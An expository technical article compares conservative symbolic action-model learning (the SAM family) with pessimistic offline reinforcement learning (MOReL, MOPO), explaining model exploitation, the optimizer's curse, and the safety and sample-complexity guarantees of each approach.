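# Conservative Symbolic Action Models and Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning Compared

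## Acting on a model learned from fixed data

Conservative action-model learning and pessimistic offline reinforcement learning both choose actions using a fixed record of past behavior. The first comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. The second comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act. In both, the learner starts from a set of trajectories, each the logged sequence of states and actions from one past execution. It cannot run experiments to collect more, so any error in what it learns remains until someone uses the result.

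People accept this restriction where trial and error is too risky. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as an example. The treatment histories of real patients can supply the data, but nobody would let a half-trained program treat patients so that it could improve. In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) give a planning example, in which tiny robots deliver drugs inside a human body and probably could not replan after a failure. They note that most earlier work on learning to plan let the agent fail, replan and refine its model. Forbidding failure also rules out exploration, since any exploratory action might fail.

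Classical offline reinforcement learning is just as strict. As *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the finished policy is used directly, and the learning objective does not include correcting it through later interaction. The field's dominant design principle has therefore been caution about actions outside the dataset.

### Planning problems and Markov decision processes

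STRIPS, a planning formalism from 1971, describes each state as a collection of facts. Stern and Juba's example has one truck, one package and three locations, A, B and C. A state specifies where the truck is and whether the package is at A, B or C or on the truck. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. Picking up the package at B requires both the truck and the package to be at B, and its effect is that the package is on the truck. A goal is a partial description of a state, such as "the package is at C". A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state that satisfies the goal.

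In one of the example's trajectories, the truck starts at A, drives to B, picks up the package, drives to C and unloads it. The learner does not have the action model, which lists the preconditions and effects of every action. Effects in this setting are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always produces the same next state.

A Markov decision process drops that restriction. Its states can be anything, including continuous quantities such as the joint angles of a robot, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. A reward function r(s, a) scores each step. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that a policy collects,

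r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onward under a given policy, and the Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s first and following the policy afterwards. The two obey a recursion, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)], which many algorithms use to learn values from single logged steps. A planning goal fits into this framework as a reward of 1 on first reaching a state that satisfies it and 0 otherwise, so that with γ below 1 the best policy in a deterministic domain is the one that gets there in the fewest steps.

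In offline reinforcement learning, the log comes from a behavior policy, which may be unknown and may be a mixture of several policies. Some methods learn a Q-function directly from the log. Others first fit a dynamics model, usually a neural network, that predicts the next state (and often the reward) from a state and an action.

### Why search finds the errors

Once the model is learned, a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal according to the model, while a policy optimizer adjusts a policy to raise its predicted return. Both searches select the best-scoring candidate rather than a random one, so the model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well the result will work. A candidate can score best because it is good or because it passes through states where the model errs in its favor.

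Suppose a learner fits the truck's trajectory with an action model that has no preconditions. This model fits the log because every logged action succeeded. Under it, a truck at A can deliver the package in one step by unloading it at C, without first driving anywhere or picking anything up. The shortest plan that works takes four steps. A planner that favors short plans therefore returns the impossible one-step plan, which looks valid only because of the model's error. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates the reinforcement learning counterpart with a maze in which a faulty dynamics model lets a route pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. This is usually called model exploitation, which means that an optimizer chooses behavior that looks good only because the learned model is wrong about it.

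*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) suggests that even a fairly accurate model can be exploited. The paper counts a model as exploitable if one policy ranks strictly above another under the model but strictly below it under the true dynamics, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. This is a demanding standard for a model to meet, because a single reversed pair makes it exploitable, even a pair that no optimizer would ever pick. Under a relaxed definition, the paper derives a safe horizon within which a planner can avoid exploitation.

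Even small, unbiased errors can make a planner overestimate the plan it chooses. If ten plans are each worth 50 and their values are estimated with independent, normally distributed noise of mean zero and standard deviation 10, the highest estimate averages 65.4. Whoever picks the top-scoring plan therefore expects about 65 and gets 50. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their table, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), lists the expected disappointment as 0.56 standard deviations of the noise for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Growth slows after that, and for normal noise the expected disappointment never exceeds √(2 ln n) standard deviations with n options. But planners compare a great many options. Ten actions and twenty steps make 10²⁰ sequences, which raises the bound to 9.6 standard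 deviations.

Ben-Haim uses two inequalities to prove that the effect is general. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and k the option with the highest true value. The estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for k, and the true value of i is at most the true value of k. The estimate minus the true value is therefore at least as large for i as for k. This difference averages zero for k, because the noise doesn't affect which option is truly best, so it must average zero or more for i.

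Expected disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values. When three options lie one standard deviation apart in true value, it is 0.54, and at three standard deviations apart it is 0.07. These figures come from the 2007 *Correction to* the paper, which fixed a simulation error that had made the original ones too small. Shared errors also do less harm. If two equally good options each have an even chance of an estimate that is too high or too low by a fixed amount, and the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time. If the errors always coincide, the figure falls to 50 percent and the bias vanishes. Candidates scored on one learned model share some of its errors. A mistake about the truck's first move affects every plan that begins with that move, but a mistake about a rarely logged transition affects only the candidates that pass through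 it, and a search can single those candidates out.

Noise in a learned model is also uneven, small where data are plentiful and large where they are thin. Suppose the logged route is known to be worth exactly 10, and nine untried routes are each worth 5. The estimates for the untried routes are unbiased and independent, with a standard deviation of 5. About 79 percent of the time, at least one of these estimates exceeds 10, and the optimizer chooses a route worth 5 instead of repeating the logged route worth 10.

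Smith and Winkler recommend being skeptical of each estimate by treating it as noisy evidence, combining it with a prior expectation, and choosing by the result. This removes the optimizer's curse if the probabilities are right, but Ben-Haim asks where those probabilities would come from. Conservative methods mostly avoid the question by penalizing or excluding options with little supporting data, which doesn't require a full probability model of the errors.

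Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) show in *MOReL* that exploitation can set in as optimization continues. In each of several simulated locomotion tasks, they logged the equivalent of one million time steps from a partly trained policy, fitted a dynamics model, and optimized a new policy on it with no safeguard. The new policy performed well at first, on par with some established offline methods of the time. After a few hundred improvement steps with the same data and model, its real performance could drop quickly, as it did for the simulated hopper, half-cheetah and walker.

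### Ross and Bagnell's result

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Their procedure, which they call Batch, samples state-action pairs from some exploration distribution ν, records what follows each, fits the best available dynamics model, and computes a policy π̂ that is near-optimal on that model. They count costs instead of rewards, so a lower total J is better. For every competing policy π′ they prove that

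J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + δ + ½[c(π̂) + c(π′)] · H · ε

Here δ is the amount by which π′ outperforms π̂ on the learned model, and good optimization keeps δ small. The term ε is the model's average prediction error on data from ν. The mismatch ratio c(π) is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often π visits a pair to how often ν samples it. The factor H = γC/(1−γ)² converts prediction error into total cost, where C is the range of the single-step cost.

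With γ = 0.99, H is 9,900 times C. Even if both mismatch ratios take their smallest possible value, 1, an average prediction error of 0.01 allows a loss of 99C, close to the maximum possible loss of 100C. The bound is also tight, as Ross and Bagnell construct cases where it holds with equality.

Ross and Bagnell consider c(π′) unavoidable, because no learner can expect to match a policy π′ that spends its time where the data are sparse. The other ratio, c(π̂), results from learning from a single batch. Nobody knows π̂ in advance, and Ross and Bagnell expect the worst case to occur in practice, because the model may badly underestimate costs where ν rarely samples, and the optimizer favors low predicted costs. If the data come from running a base policy π₀, and π̂ visits states that π₀ never reaches, the ratio has no upper limit and π̂ can be arbitrarily worse than π₀. Bounded costs cap the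 loss at C/(1−γ), but below that cap even a perfect fit to the training data rules out very little. Sampling every state and action uniformly would limit the mismatch, but the bound would then grow with the number of states and actions, and someone given an existing log cannot choose how it was collected.

### What new data would repair

Ross and Bagnell's own solution is to keep collecting data. Their iterative method, an extension of DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), draws half of each round's new transitions from ν and half from running the current policy in the real system. It then refits the model to all the data so far and optimizes the policy again. If a policy leads to a region that only looks good under the model, the next round's data include the true transitions from that region. The ratio c(π̂) drops out of the bound, leaving only c(π′). If the method still fails to find a good policy,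 the reason is that no model in the chosen class fits the collected data well, whereas Batch can fail even when its model fits its data well.

The experiments compared the iterative method with Batch on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state, using three ways of gathering exploration data. In each of two hovering tasks, the iterative method learned to hover well with all three, while Batch did so with only one. So planning on a model learned from a single batch can succeed if the batch happens to suit the resulting policy.

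Ordinary online reinforcement learning gets the same correction without special design. As Levine and colleagues explain, a policy that acts in the environment tries the actions its Q-function overestimates, and the worse-than-predicted outcomes bring the estimates down. An offline learner never sees those outcomes, so the errors build up with each round of training. Their tutorial also shows how much the missing feedback matters in an easier problem, where the learner sees the optimal action for every logged state and only has to copy it. With an error rate of ε on the logged states, the best possible guarantee over N steps allows on the order of N²ε mistakes. If the learner can also collect optimal actions for the states it reaches itself, this falls to the order of Nε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, these expressions give 10 and 0.1 mistakes, respectively.

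Repairing a learned model without new trajectories requires another source of information. RENEW uses judgments about which of two imagined transitions is more physically plausible. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 such judgments raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 percent, although a program with access to the true dynamics made the judgments in place of humans.

A learner that can't collect data beyond a fixed log has to choose how to treat what the log leaves uncertain. Safe Action Model learning (SAM) allows only actions that can be proven applicable from the trajectories. Two reinforcement learning methods, MOPO and MOReL, penalize or block the uncertain parts of a dynamics model, and a third, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), lowers value estimates. These methods are clearly similar, but an action whose precondition fails is not obviously the same kind of failure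 as a return that falls short of its estimate. Do the methods guard against one failure or several, and how do their guarantees and the data needed for them differ?

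## Admitting only actions that the data prove applicable

When a failed action is intolerable, the planner must guarantee before the first step that its plan will reach the goal. Stern and Juba call this task safe model-free planning. Given an initial state, a goal and a set of trajectories, the planner must return a plan that works in the real domain. All the trajectories are successful executions with fully recorded states, so they contain no example of an action failing.

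Stern and Juba contrast their approach with work by Walsh and Littman, whose learner made optimistic assumptions about untested preconditions and effects. Optimism suits an agent that can tolerate mistakes, since each failed action exposes an error in the model. Stern and Juba instead assume the worst about everything the log leaves open, because their approach is for agents that cannot tolerate a failure, even one that would improve the model.

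### What a log settles about an action

In their notation, a state assigns a value to each variable in a set X. The truck domain has two variables, one for where the truck is and one for where the package is. A precondition or effect is a single assignment, such as "truck at B". The learner cuts every trajectory into triples (s, a, s′), each consisting of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. For each action a, the triples put bounds on the unknown preconditions and effects:

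∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s

⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′

The intersections and the union run over all logged triples that contain a, and s′ \ s is the set of assignments that hold after the action but not before it.

A precondition holds in the state s before every successful execution of the action, so an assignment missing from any of these states is not a precondition. An assignment that holds in all of them may do so by coincidence, and the action may have no preconditions at all, so the lower bound is the empty set. Effects can be confirmed from the log as well as ruled out. An assignment that holds in the later state s′ but not in s must be an effect, and one that is missing from any s′ cannot be.

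Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, restate these bounds as three rules that apply to each triple:

- A fact that does not hold before the action is not a precondition.
- A fact that does not hold after the action is not an effect.
- A fact that holds after the action but not before it is an effect.

The rules eliminate exactly those action models that contradict the log. Many models usually remain, and the real one is among them, but so are dangerous ones, such as the model without preconditions that allowed the one-step delivery. Several well-known learning algorithms require only that a model be consistent with the log, so they can return a dangerous one.

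Stern and Juba choose the surviving model with the most preconditions and the fewest effects. To find it, the SAM algorithm starts with every fact as a precondition of every action and with no effects. It then goes through the triples, deleting preconditions by the first rule and adding effects by the third. It doesn't need the second rule, because it never adds an effect without proof. SAM leaves out actions that do not appear in the log.

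From the first trajectory of the truck example, in which the truck starts at A and takes the package from B to C, the learner gets four actions:

| Action | Learned preconditions | Learned effect |
|---|---|---|
| Move from A to B | Truck at A, package at B | Truck at B |
| Pick up at B | Truck at B, package at B | Package on truck |
| Move from B to C | Truck at B, package on truck | Truck at C |
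| Unload at C | Truck at C, package on truck | Package at C |

The entries for picking up and unloading are exactly right. The model no longer allows the impossible one-step plan, because unloading at C now requires the truck to be there with the package on board. The entries for the two moves are too strict. A truck can drive from B to C without a package, but the entry requires one because the truck was carrying one the only time it made that move in the log.

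To remove both surplus preconditions, a second trajectory must include each move with the package somewhere else. The truck's own location is then the only assignment common to all the states before that move. The planner can then find a plan for any task that these four actions can achieve. It still cannot plan to pick up a package at A, because neither trajectory contains an example of that action.

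### Why an accepted plan cannot fail

An action model is safe if, whenever it allows an action in a state, the real model allows the action there too and produces the same next state. Stern and Juba prove that the model with the most preconditions and the fewest effects is safe.

Applicability follows from the first bound. If the learned model allows action a in state s, s satisfies all the learned preconditions. The real preconditions are a subset of these, so s satisfies them too.

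When the learned model allows a, it predicts the next state correctly. Each effect that the learner recorded is a change that a caused in the log, so each is a real effect. The learner could still have missed a real effect. Suppose that a always sets some variable x to the value v, but the learned model has no such effect. If x had a different value before any logged use of a, the log would contain a change, and the third rule would have added the effect. So x must have equaled v before every logged use, which puts "x equals v" in the intersection of the earlier states and makes it a learned precondition. The learned model therefore allows a only where x already equals v, and there the missing effect changes nothing.

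If picking up a package also closed the truck's door, and the door was already closed at every logged pickup, the learner would not discover this effect, but it would require a closed door for every pickup. After the first logged pickup with an open door, the learner would both add the effect and delete the precondition.

The result extends from single actions to whole plans. The initial state is known, so the first action works and leads to the predicted state, the second action works in that state, and so on until the plan actually reaches the goal. This property is called soundness, and it holds for any plan an ordinary planner finds with the learned model, however many candidates it compares. The learned model may still differ greatly from the real one, but only by forbidding actions in states where they would have worked. Searching over plans with such a model therefore cannot make a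 plan look better than it is.

Juba and colleagues show that a less strict model could not offer the same guarantee. Suppose another model allows an action in a state where SAM forbids it. That state must lack some fact that held before every logged use of the action. If that fact were a real precondition, the log would be the same, but the action would fail in that state. SAM's model therefore allows every plan that can be proved safe from the same trajectories.

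### How many trajectories are enough

Soundness by itself is easy to achieve. Given no trajectories, SAM returns a model without actions, which produces no faulty plans because it produces almost no plans. A useful guarantee must also limit how often the planner fails to find a plan. No finite log can rule out such failures, since an action may be too rare to appear in it. Stern and Juba therefore prove approximate completeness.

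They assume an unknown probability distribution over problems, each paired with a trajectory that solves it. The log is a random sample from this distribution, and so is the new problem, although its trajectory stays hidden. The distribution can have any form, and the trajectories can come from a human expert or another planner. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model admits a plan for a new problem with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that the number of trajectories m satisfies

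m ≥ (2 ln d) · |A|/ε · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of state variables, and d the largest number of values any variable can take.

The proof allots half of the permitted failure rate ε to actions missing from the log. An action is common if a random trajectory contains it with probability at least ε/(2|A|). Together, the rarer actions appear in at most a fraction ε/2 of trajectories, so the learner can miss all of them and stay within this half. The probability that a given common action is absent from all m trajectories is at most (1 − ε/(2|A|))^m. With m as large as the theorem requires, this is at most δ/(2|A|), so the log contains every common action with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

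The other half is for surplus preconditions. Some sets of preconditions would block a common action in more than a share ε/2 of trajectories. The learner can end up with such a set only if none of those trajectories is in the log, because a single one would have deleted a precondition responsible for the block. For each such set, the probability of this is at most (1 − ε/2)^m. Stern and Juba count at most d^(|X|·|A|) possible sets, and m is large enough to keep their combined probability below δ/2. (Strictly, the base should be d + 1, since a set can also leave a variable unrestricted, but this only changes a constant.) Surplus preconditions may well survive, but they rarely matter for problems from the same source. If the log passes both tests, the hidden trajectory of a new problem is a valid plan under the learned model with probability at least 1 − ε, so there is at least one plan to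 find.

The truck domain has 2 variables, up to 4 values and 12 actions. With ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 3,300 trajectories, which is a lot for such a small domain. The number is high partly because an action counts as common even if it appears in only one trajectory in 240, and partly because the formula is loose. When the two halves of the proof are calculated separately for the truck domain, the half about missing actions needs about 1,320 trajectories and the half about surplus preconditions needs about 830, even with the stricter count, so 1,320 would be enough for both.

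Increasing confidence requires far fewer additional examples than covering more problems. Cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the number of examples needed to about 5,500, whereas the same cut in ε multiplies it by 100. This number grows linearly with the number of variables and only slightly faster than linearly with the number of actions, which is modest for a learning problem of this kind. Researchers believe that even learning to predict the output of a finite-state machine is intractable in general, but SAM needs only a model that suffices for most problems, even if it is inaccurate.

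The safety proof does not depend on the distribution of problems, so a plan for an unusual problem is as certain to work as any other. Approximate completeness holds only for problems drawn from the same distribution as those in the log and, if another planner produced the log, only for problems that planner could solve. A failure to find a plan is therefore weak evidence that none exists. If 90 percent of problems are solvable and ε is 0.1, up to 47 percent of the failures can be on solvable problems.

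### From single actions to parameterized ones

The truck model above treats "move from A to B" and "move from B to C" as unrelated actions, so the learner must see each one. The number of such actions grows quickly as objects are added, and a model learned for stacking eight blocks can't be used for nine. Juba and colleagues instead learn parameterized actions, such as Move(truck, from, to), which planning researchers call lifted. The learner replaces the objects in each triple with the corresponding parameter names and applies the three rules as before. Anything it learns from a drive between A and B then applies to every pair of locations.

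Parameters also prevent many surplus preconditions. A lifted action's preconditions can refer only to its own parameters, and the package is not a parameter of Move, so the package's location can never become a precondition for driving. In the paper's version of the truck example, one trajectory in which the truck drives from A to B and on to C is enough to learn Move completely. A second trajectory, which includes loading the package, completes Load, and a third completes Unload. Learning from so few trajectories depends on the preconditions in the real domain also referring only to each action's parameters. If the state of some other object could prevent the truck from driving, the learner could not express that condition, and the safety proof would no longer apply.

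The lifted completeness theorem requires

m ≥ (1/ε) · (2L ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

trajectories, where L counts the ways of filling the slots of the domain's relations with the parameters of its actions. The factor ln 3 arises because each resulting fact can appear in a precondition or effect set as true, as false or not at all. The number of objects does not appear in the formula. Juba and colleagues count two relations in the truck domain, which makes L equal to 6, and with ε = δ = 0.05 they obtain 324 trajectories. (Treating the package's own location as a third relation makes L equal to 8 and raises the figure to 412.) For the same ε and δ, the earlier formula gives about 7,300.

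When two parameters stand for the same object, the logged effects can be ambiguous. If an action applied to the pair (o, o) makes some fact true of o, the effect could belong to the first parameter, the second or both. The basic lifted algorithm assumes that different parameters always stand for different objects. An extended version allows the action only where the ambiguity makes no difference, for example where both parameters are again the same object. In the worst case, the size of the resulting model is exponential in the number of unresolved ambiguities.

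In May 2026, Mordoch, Karat and colleagues proved in *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations* that no safe learner can do fundamentally better than SAM in the worst case. Their proof uses a domain with many flags, where every action switches on all of them. Each problem starts with exactly one flag off. In a small share of the problems, 4ε, the goal requires one particular action and all the flags on. If the log never contains that action taken with that flag off, the learner cannot tell whether the action switches the flag on, so no safe model can rely on that effect. To keep its failure rate below ε, the learner must be able to solve about three quarters of the problems in that 4ε share, so it must see a large share of all the combinations of an action and a flag. The number of trajectories this takes is proportional to the number of actions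 times the number of facts, divided by ε. SAM's requirement grows at the same rate.

Ordinary planning benchmarks are much easier. Juba and colleagues tested lifted SAM on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, giving it one triple at a time until the learned model was equivalent to the real one. One trajectory was enough in eleven domains, and Parking needed two. They compared SAM with FAMA, which learns a consistent model but gives no safety guarantee. In the Floortile domain, with two robots on a five-by-four floor, SAM needed 16 triples and FAMA needed 52. In the largest Parking problems, with 8 curbs and 14 cars, SAM needed 72 and FAMA needed 98.

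These domains have between one and seven lifted actions. A single trajectory applies the same few actions to many different objects, so coincidental preconditions soon disappear. The experimenters also chose domains in which different parameters always stand for different objects, and they knew when to stop because they could compare the learned model with the real one, which a user would not have. Stopping late does no harm with SAM, because once it has found the correct model, further data from the same domain cannot change it. FAMA, however, may add wrong facts or remove correct ones as it processes more triples.

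### Numeric quantities

Fuel levels and worker counts need a different kind of bound, because a finite log cannot contain every value. In *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*, Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues assume that the numeric preconditions of an action are linear inequalities that must all hold. The points that satisfy them form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of these points stays inside the set. Every logged use of the action succeeded, so the set contains every logged point and therefore their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. The algorithm, N-SAM, uses this hull as the precondition. It learns the effects by linear regression, assuming that each new value is a linear function of the old ones.

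N-SAM forbids an action with n relevant quantities until it has at least n + 1 observations of that action in general position, because fewer points do not enclose any volume and do not determine the regression. In the Farmland domain, for example, the action that moves a worker between adjacent farms has three relevant quantities, which are the number of workers on each of the two farms and a running cost. Three logged uses had the values (2, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (11, 0, 0), so N-SAM needs a fourth observation before it can allow the action.

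An improved version, N-SAM\*, builds the hull in the lower-dimensional space that the observations span and adds equations that restrict the action to this space. In the Farmland example, it allows the action inside the triangle formed by the three points, provided the second farm has no workers, as in every observation. N-SAM\* can allow an action after one observation, but only at the same numeric values. The regression may then have many solutions, but they all agree wherever the model allows the action. Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe learner can allow more from the same data.

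Safety thus extends to numeric quantities, at least with exact arithmetic, but approximate completeness does not. Even if each precondition is a single linear inequality in two quantities, no fixed number of trajectories is enough for every distribution. For instance, if the logged points lie on a circle, each new point on it falls outside the convex hull of the earlier ones, so some linear inequality consistent with the log excludes it.

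In practice the numeric versions did better than this suggests. Mordoch and colleagues tested them on ten domains, using up to 80 problems for training and 20 for testing. In Zenotravel, an air travel domain, models that N-SAM\* learned from a few trajectories solved 75 percent of the test problems, while N-SAM's solved none. Neither version led to an inapplicable plan. PlanMiner, a numeric learner without a safety guarantee, led to inapplicable plans for 31 percent of the test problems in the Counters domain, 36 percent in Rovers, 75 percent in Farmland and 100 percent in Sailing. But PlanMiner mostly solved more problems than the safe learners in Depots, Driverlog and Rovers.

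### Conditional effects and several agents

All of these proofs assume that an action has the same effects wherever it is applicable. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. (PDDL is the standard language for describing planning domains.) A small change to this example makes basic SAM unsafe. Suppose the reaction occurs only in patients who have both the rare blood type and a second condition, and the log includes patients with each of these but none with both. SAM does not keep the absence of either condition as a precondition, because each was present at least once when the medicine was given. The learned model therefore allows the medicine for a patient with both and predicts no reaction.

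Their algorithm, Conditional-SAM, restores safety by tracking every combination of facts that might trigger an effect, up to a size n set by the user. The bound on the number of trajectories contains the factor (2e|F|/n)^n, where |F| is the number of facts and e is about 2.718. With 20 facts, this factor is about 109 for single triggers, 2,960 for pairs and 47,600 for triples. A matching lower bound proves that no safe learner can avoid this kind of growth. Actions with random effects require a different definition of safety, since no model can predict their exact next state.

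The 2026 paper by Mordoch and colleagues that supplied the lower bound for SAM is mainly about several agents acting at once. If two agents act in the same step and a new fact appears, either action may have caused it. The paper's MA-SAM algorithm records that at least one of the two actions has this effect and looks for other steps that rule one of them out. If the two actions always occur together, more data cannot show which one caused the fact, so MA-SAM leaves both out of the model. A second algorithm, MA-SAM+, then learns the pair as a single combined action, because the data do show their joint effect. In the Depots domain, after ten logged joint steps, MA-SAM+'s models solved 73 percent of the test problems, while MA-SAM's solved none.

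## Penalizing or blocking uncertain parts of a dynamics model

SAM can forbid everything unproven because symbolic preconditions are simple enough to establish from a log. A neural network dynamics model has no preconditions and predicts a next state for every state and action, however far from the data. Without further assumptions, no finite log can prove any of these predictions correct, so a learner that accepted only proven predictions would have none to plan with.

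Many unproven predictions are still accurate. For example, a model fitted to a robot walking at several speeds will probably predict well at the speeds in between. MOPO and MOReL, which two teams developed at the same time in 2020, use such predictions by letting the policy go beyond the data where the model seems reliable. Both discourage it from going where the model seems unreliable.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) argues that a good policy often has to go beyond the logged data, because the logged behavior is usually mediocre and may have served a different task. The paper also found that learned models work surprisingly well without any safeguard. It tested MBPO, a model-based method designed for agents that keep collecting data, on twelve fixed datasets. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, MBPO averaged 23.5, compared with 4.1 in published results for SAC,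 the model-free algorithm MBPO uses internally. One likely reason is that a dynamics model learns from every transition, even when rewards are rare. It is also trained by ordinary supervised learning, which is more stable than fitting a Q-function to its own estimates.

Kidambi and colleagues similarly observe that, while most offline methods of the time kept the learned policy close to the behavior policy, a learner with a model can instead restrict which states the policy visits. The policy may then choose actions that the behavior policy never took, as long as they keep it in familiar states.

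### MOReL: a dead end for unknown actions

MOReL first fits a dynamics model P̂ to the log and then sorts all state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair (s, a) is known if the learner can guarantee that

D(P̂(·|s, a), P(·|s, a)) ≤ α

Here P is the true dynamics, α is a tolerance, and D is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the model gives a robot a 70 percent chance of staying upright and the true chance is 60 percent, the distance is at least 0.1. All other pairs are unknown, including those where the model is accurate but the learner cannot tell. As in SAM, a lack of proof counts against an action. Kidambi and colleagues call the sorting rule an unknown state-action detector.

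The learner then builds a pessimistic decision process. Known pairs keep their rewards and the transitions of the learned model. Every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which no action can leave and where each step gives a reward of −κ. In the theory, κ is R, the largest absolute value a reward can have, so no state is worse than HALT. Finally, the learner uses any standard algorithm to find a good policy for this process. The optimizer can no longer exploit a false prediction about an unknown pair, because the process doesn't contain that prediction.

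Let J(π) be the return of a policy π in the real environment and Jₚ(π) its return in the pessimistic process. (Ross and Bagnell's J was a cost, whereas here higher is better.) Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the difference in both directions:

Jₚ(π) ≤ J(π) + S + A

Jₚ(π) ≥ J(π) − S − A − 2R/(1−γ) · E[γᵀ]

with

S = 2R/(1−γ) · D(ρ₀, ρ̂₀)

A = 2γR/(1−γ)² · α

The term S accounts for error in the learner's estimate ρ̂₀ of the true initial-state distribution ρ₀. The term A accounts for the small errors that remain in the known region and build up over time. To derive A, Kidambi and colleagues compare the pessimistic process with a copy that has the same HALT rule but the true dynamics. If two distributions are within α of each other, their random draws can be linked so that the outcomes match with probability at least 1 − α. The two runs therefore still agree after t steps with probability at least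 (1 − α)ᵗ. After they first differ, their rewards differ by at most 2R per step, and the discounted sum of these differences is at most A.

In the last term, T is the number of steps before π first takes an unknown action in the real environment. γᵀ is 1 if π does so immediately and 0 if it never does, because T is then infinite. With γ = 0.99, γᵀ is 0.37 when T is 100 and 0.007 when T is 500. The factor 2R/(1−γ) is the gap between the best return that could follow and the return from HALT.

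This last term appears only in the lower bound. The pessimistic process can therefore greatly undervalue a policy that soon enters unknown regions, but it can overvalue a policy by at most S + A, however far the policy goes into them, which protects against model exploitation.

Applying the lower bound to the optimal policy π\* and the upper bound to the learned policy π̂ gives

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ e + 2S + 2A + 2R/(1−γ) · E[γᵀ\*]

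where e is how far the optimizer falls short of the best policy in the pessimistic process and T\* is the value of T for π\*. Ross and Bagnell's mismatch ratio for the learned policy has no counterpart here, so only the optimal policy needs good coverage. They removed that ratio by collecting new data, whereas MOReL does so by making unfamiliar regions unattractive.

With more data from the same behavior policy, S and A shrink toward zero, leaving the loss from T\*. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in the worst case no offline method can avoid much of this loss. A similar bound holds if the behavior policy replaces π\*. Given enough data, the behavior policy never takes an unknown action, so the learned policy should be at least about as good as the behavior policy.

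### MOPO: a price for model error

MOPO subtracts from each reward an amount that depends on how wrong the model might be, rather than sorting actions into two classes. The size of this deduction comes from an exact formula for the difference between a policy's return in the learned model, Ĵ(π), and its real return, J(π).

Imagine running π in the learned model for the first j transitions and in the real environment from then on, and let Wⱼ be the expected return. W₀ is then J(π), and as j grows without limit, Wⱼ approaches Ĵ(π). Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ differ only in whether the learned dynamics T̂ or the true dynamics T produce one particular transition, after which both runs continue in the real environment. If V is the value function of π in the real environment, swapping that transition changes the return by γʲ⁺¹ times the average of

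G(s, a) = E[V(s′) under T̂] − E[V(s′) under T]

over the pairs that π reaches in the model after j transitions. Adding up the changes for all j cancels the intermediate returns and leaves the telescoping lemma:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ · Σ[G]

Here Σ[G] is the expected discounted sum of G along the path that π takes in the learned model. The learner can simulate that path, so the only unknown is G.

G depends on the true dynamics and the true value function, so the learner needs an upper bound on its size. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, values lie between 0 and r_max/(1−γ), and the size of G is at most c times the total variation distance between T̂ and T, with c = r_max/(1−γ). If rewards can be as low as −r_max, c must be twice as large. Alternatively, one can assume that V changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. In a deterministic environment, the size of G is then at most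 L times the distance between the predicted and the true next state. This second bound uses the geometry of the state space, but its assumption is usually impossible to check, so Yu and colleagues prefer the first.

They call a function u(s, a) an admissible error estimator if it is at least as large as the distance between T̂ and T for every state and action. Given such a function, MOPO replaces the reward with

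r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where λ = γc

and optimizes the policy in the learned model as usual. By the telescoping lemma, the penalized return J̃(π) is never higher than the real return J(π). Let ε(π) = Σ[u] be the model error that π is expected to meet along its path, discounted and summed. For the learned policy π̂ and any other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) = Ĵ(π) − λε(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λε(π)

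The second inequality holds because π̂ maximizes the penalized return. The bound subtracts the error of π twice because the learner subtracts it as a penalty and the model may already have underestimated the return of π by the same amount. Because these inequalities hold for every π, the return of the learned policy is at least the maximum of J(π) − 2λε(π) over all π.

Suppose the behavior policy has a return of 10 and λε = 0.5, a policy slightly outside the data has a return of 14 and λε = 1, and a policy far outside has a return of 30 and λε = 12. Subtracting 2λε from each return gives guarantees of 9, 12 and 6, so the learned policy returns at least 12. Leaving the data raises the guarantee when the gain in return exceeds twice the added penalty. MOPO does not require these figures, because maximizing the penalized return is enough to achieve the best of the guarantees.

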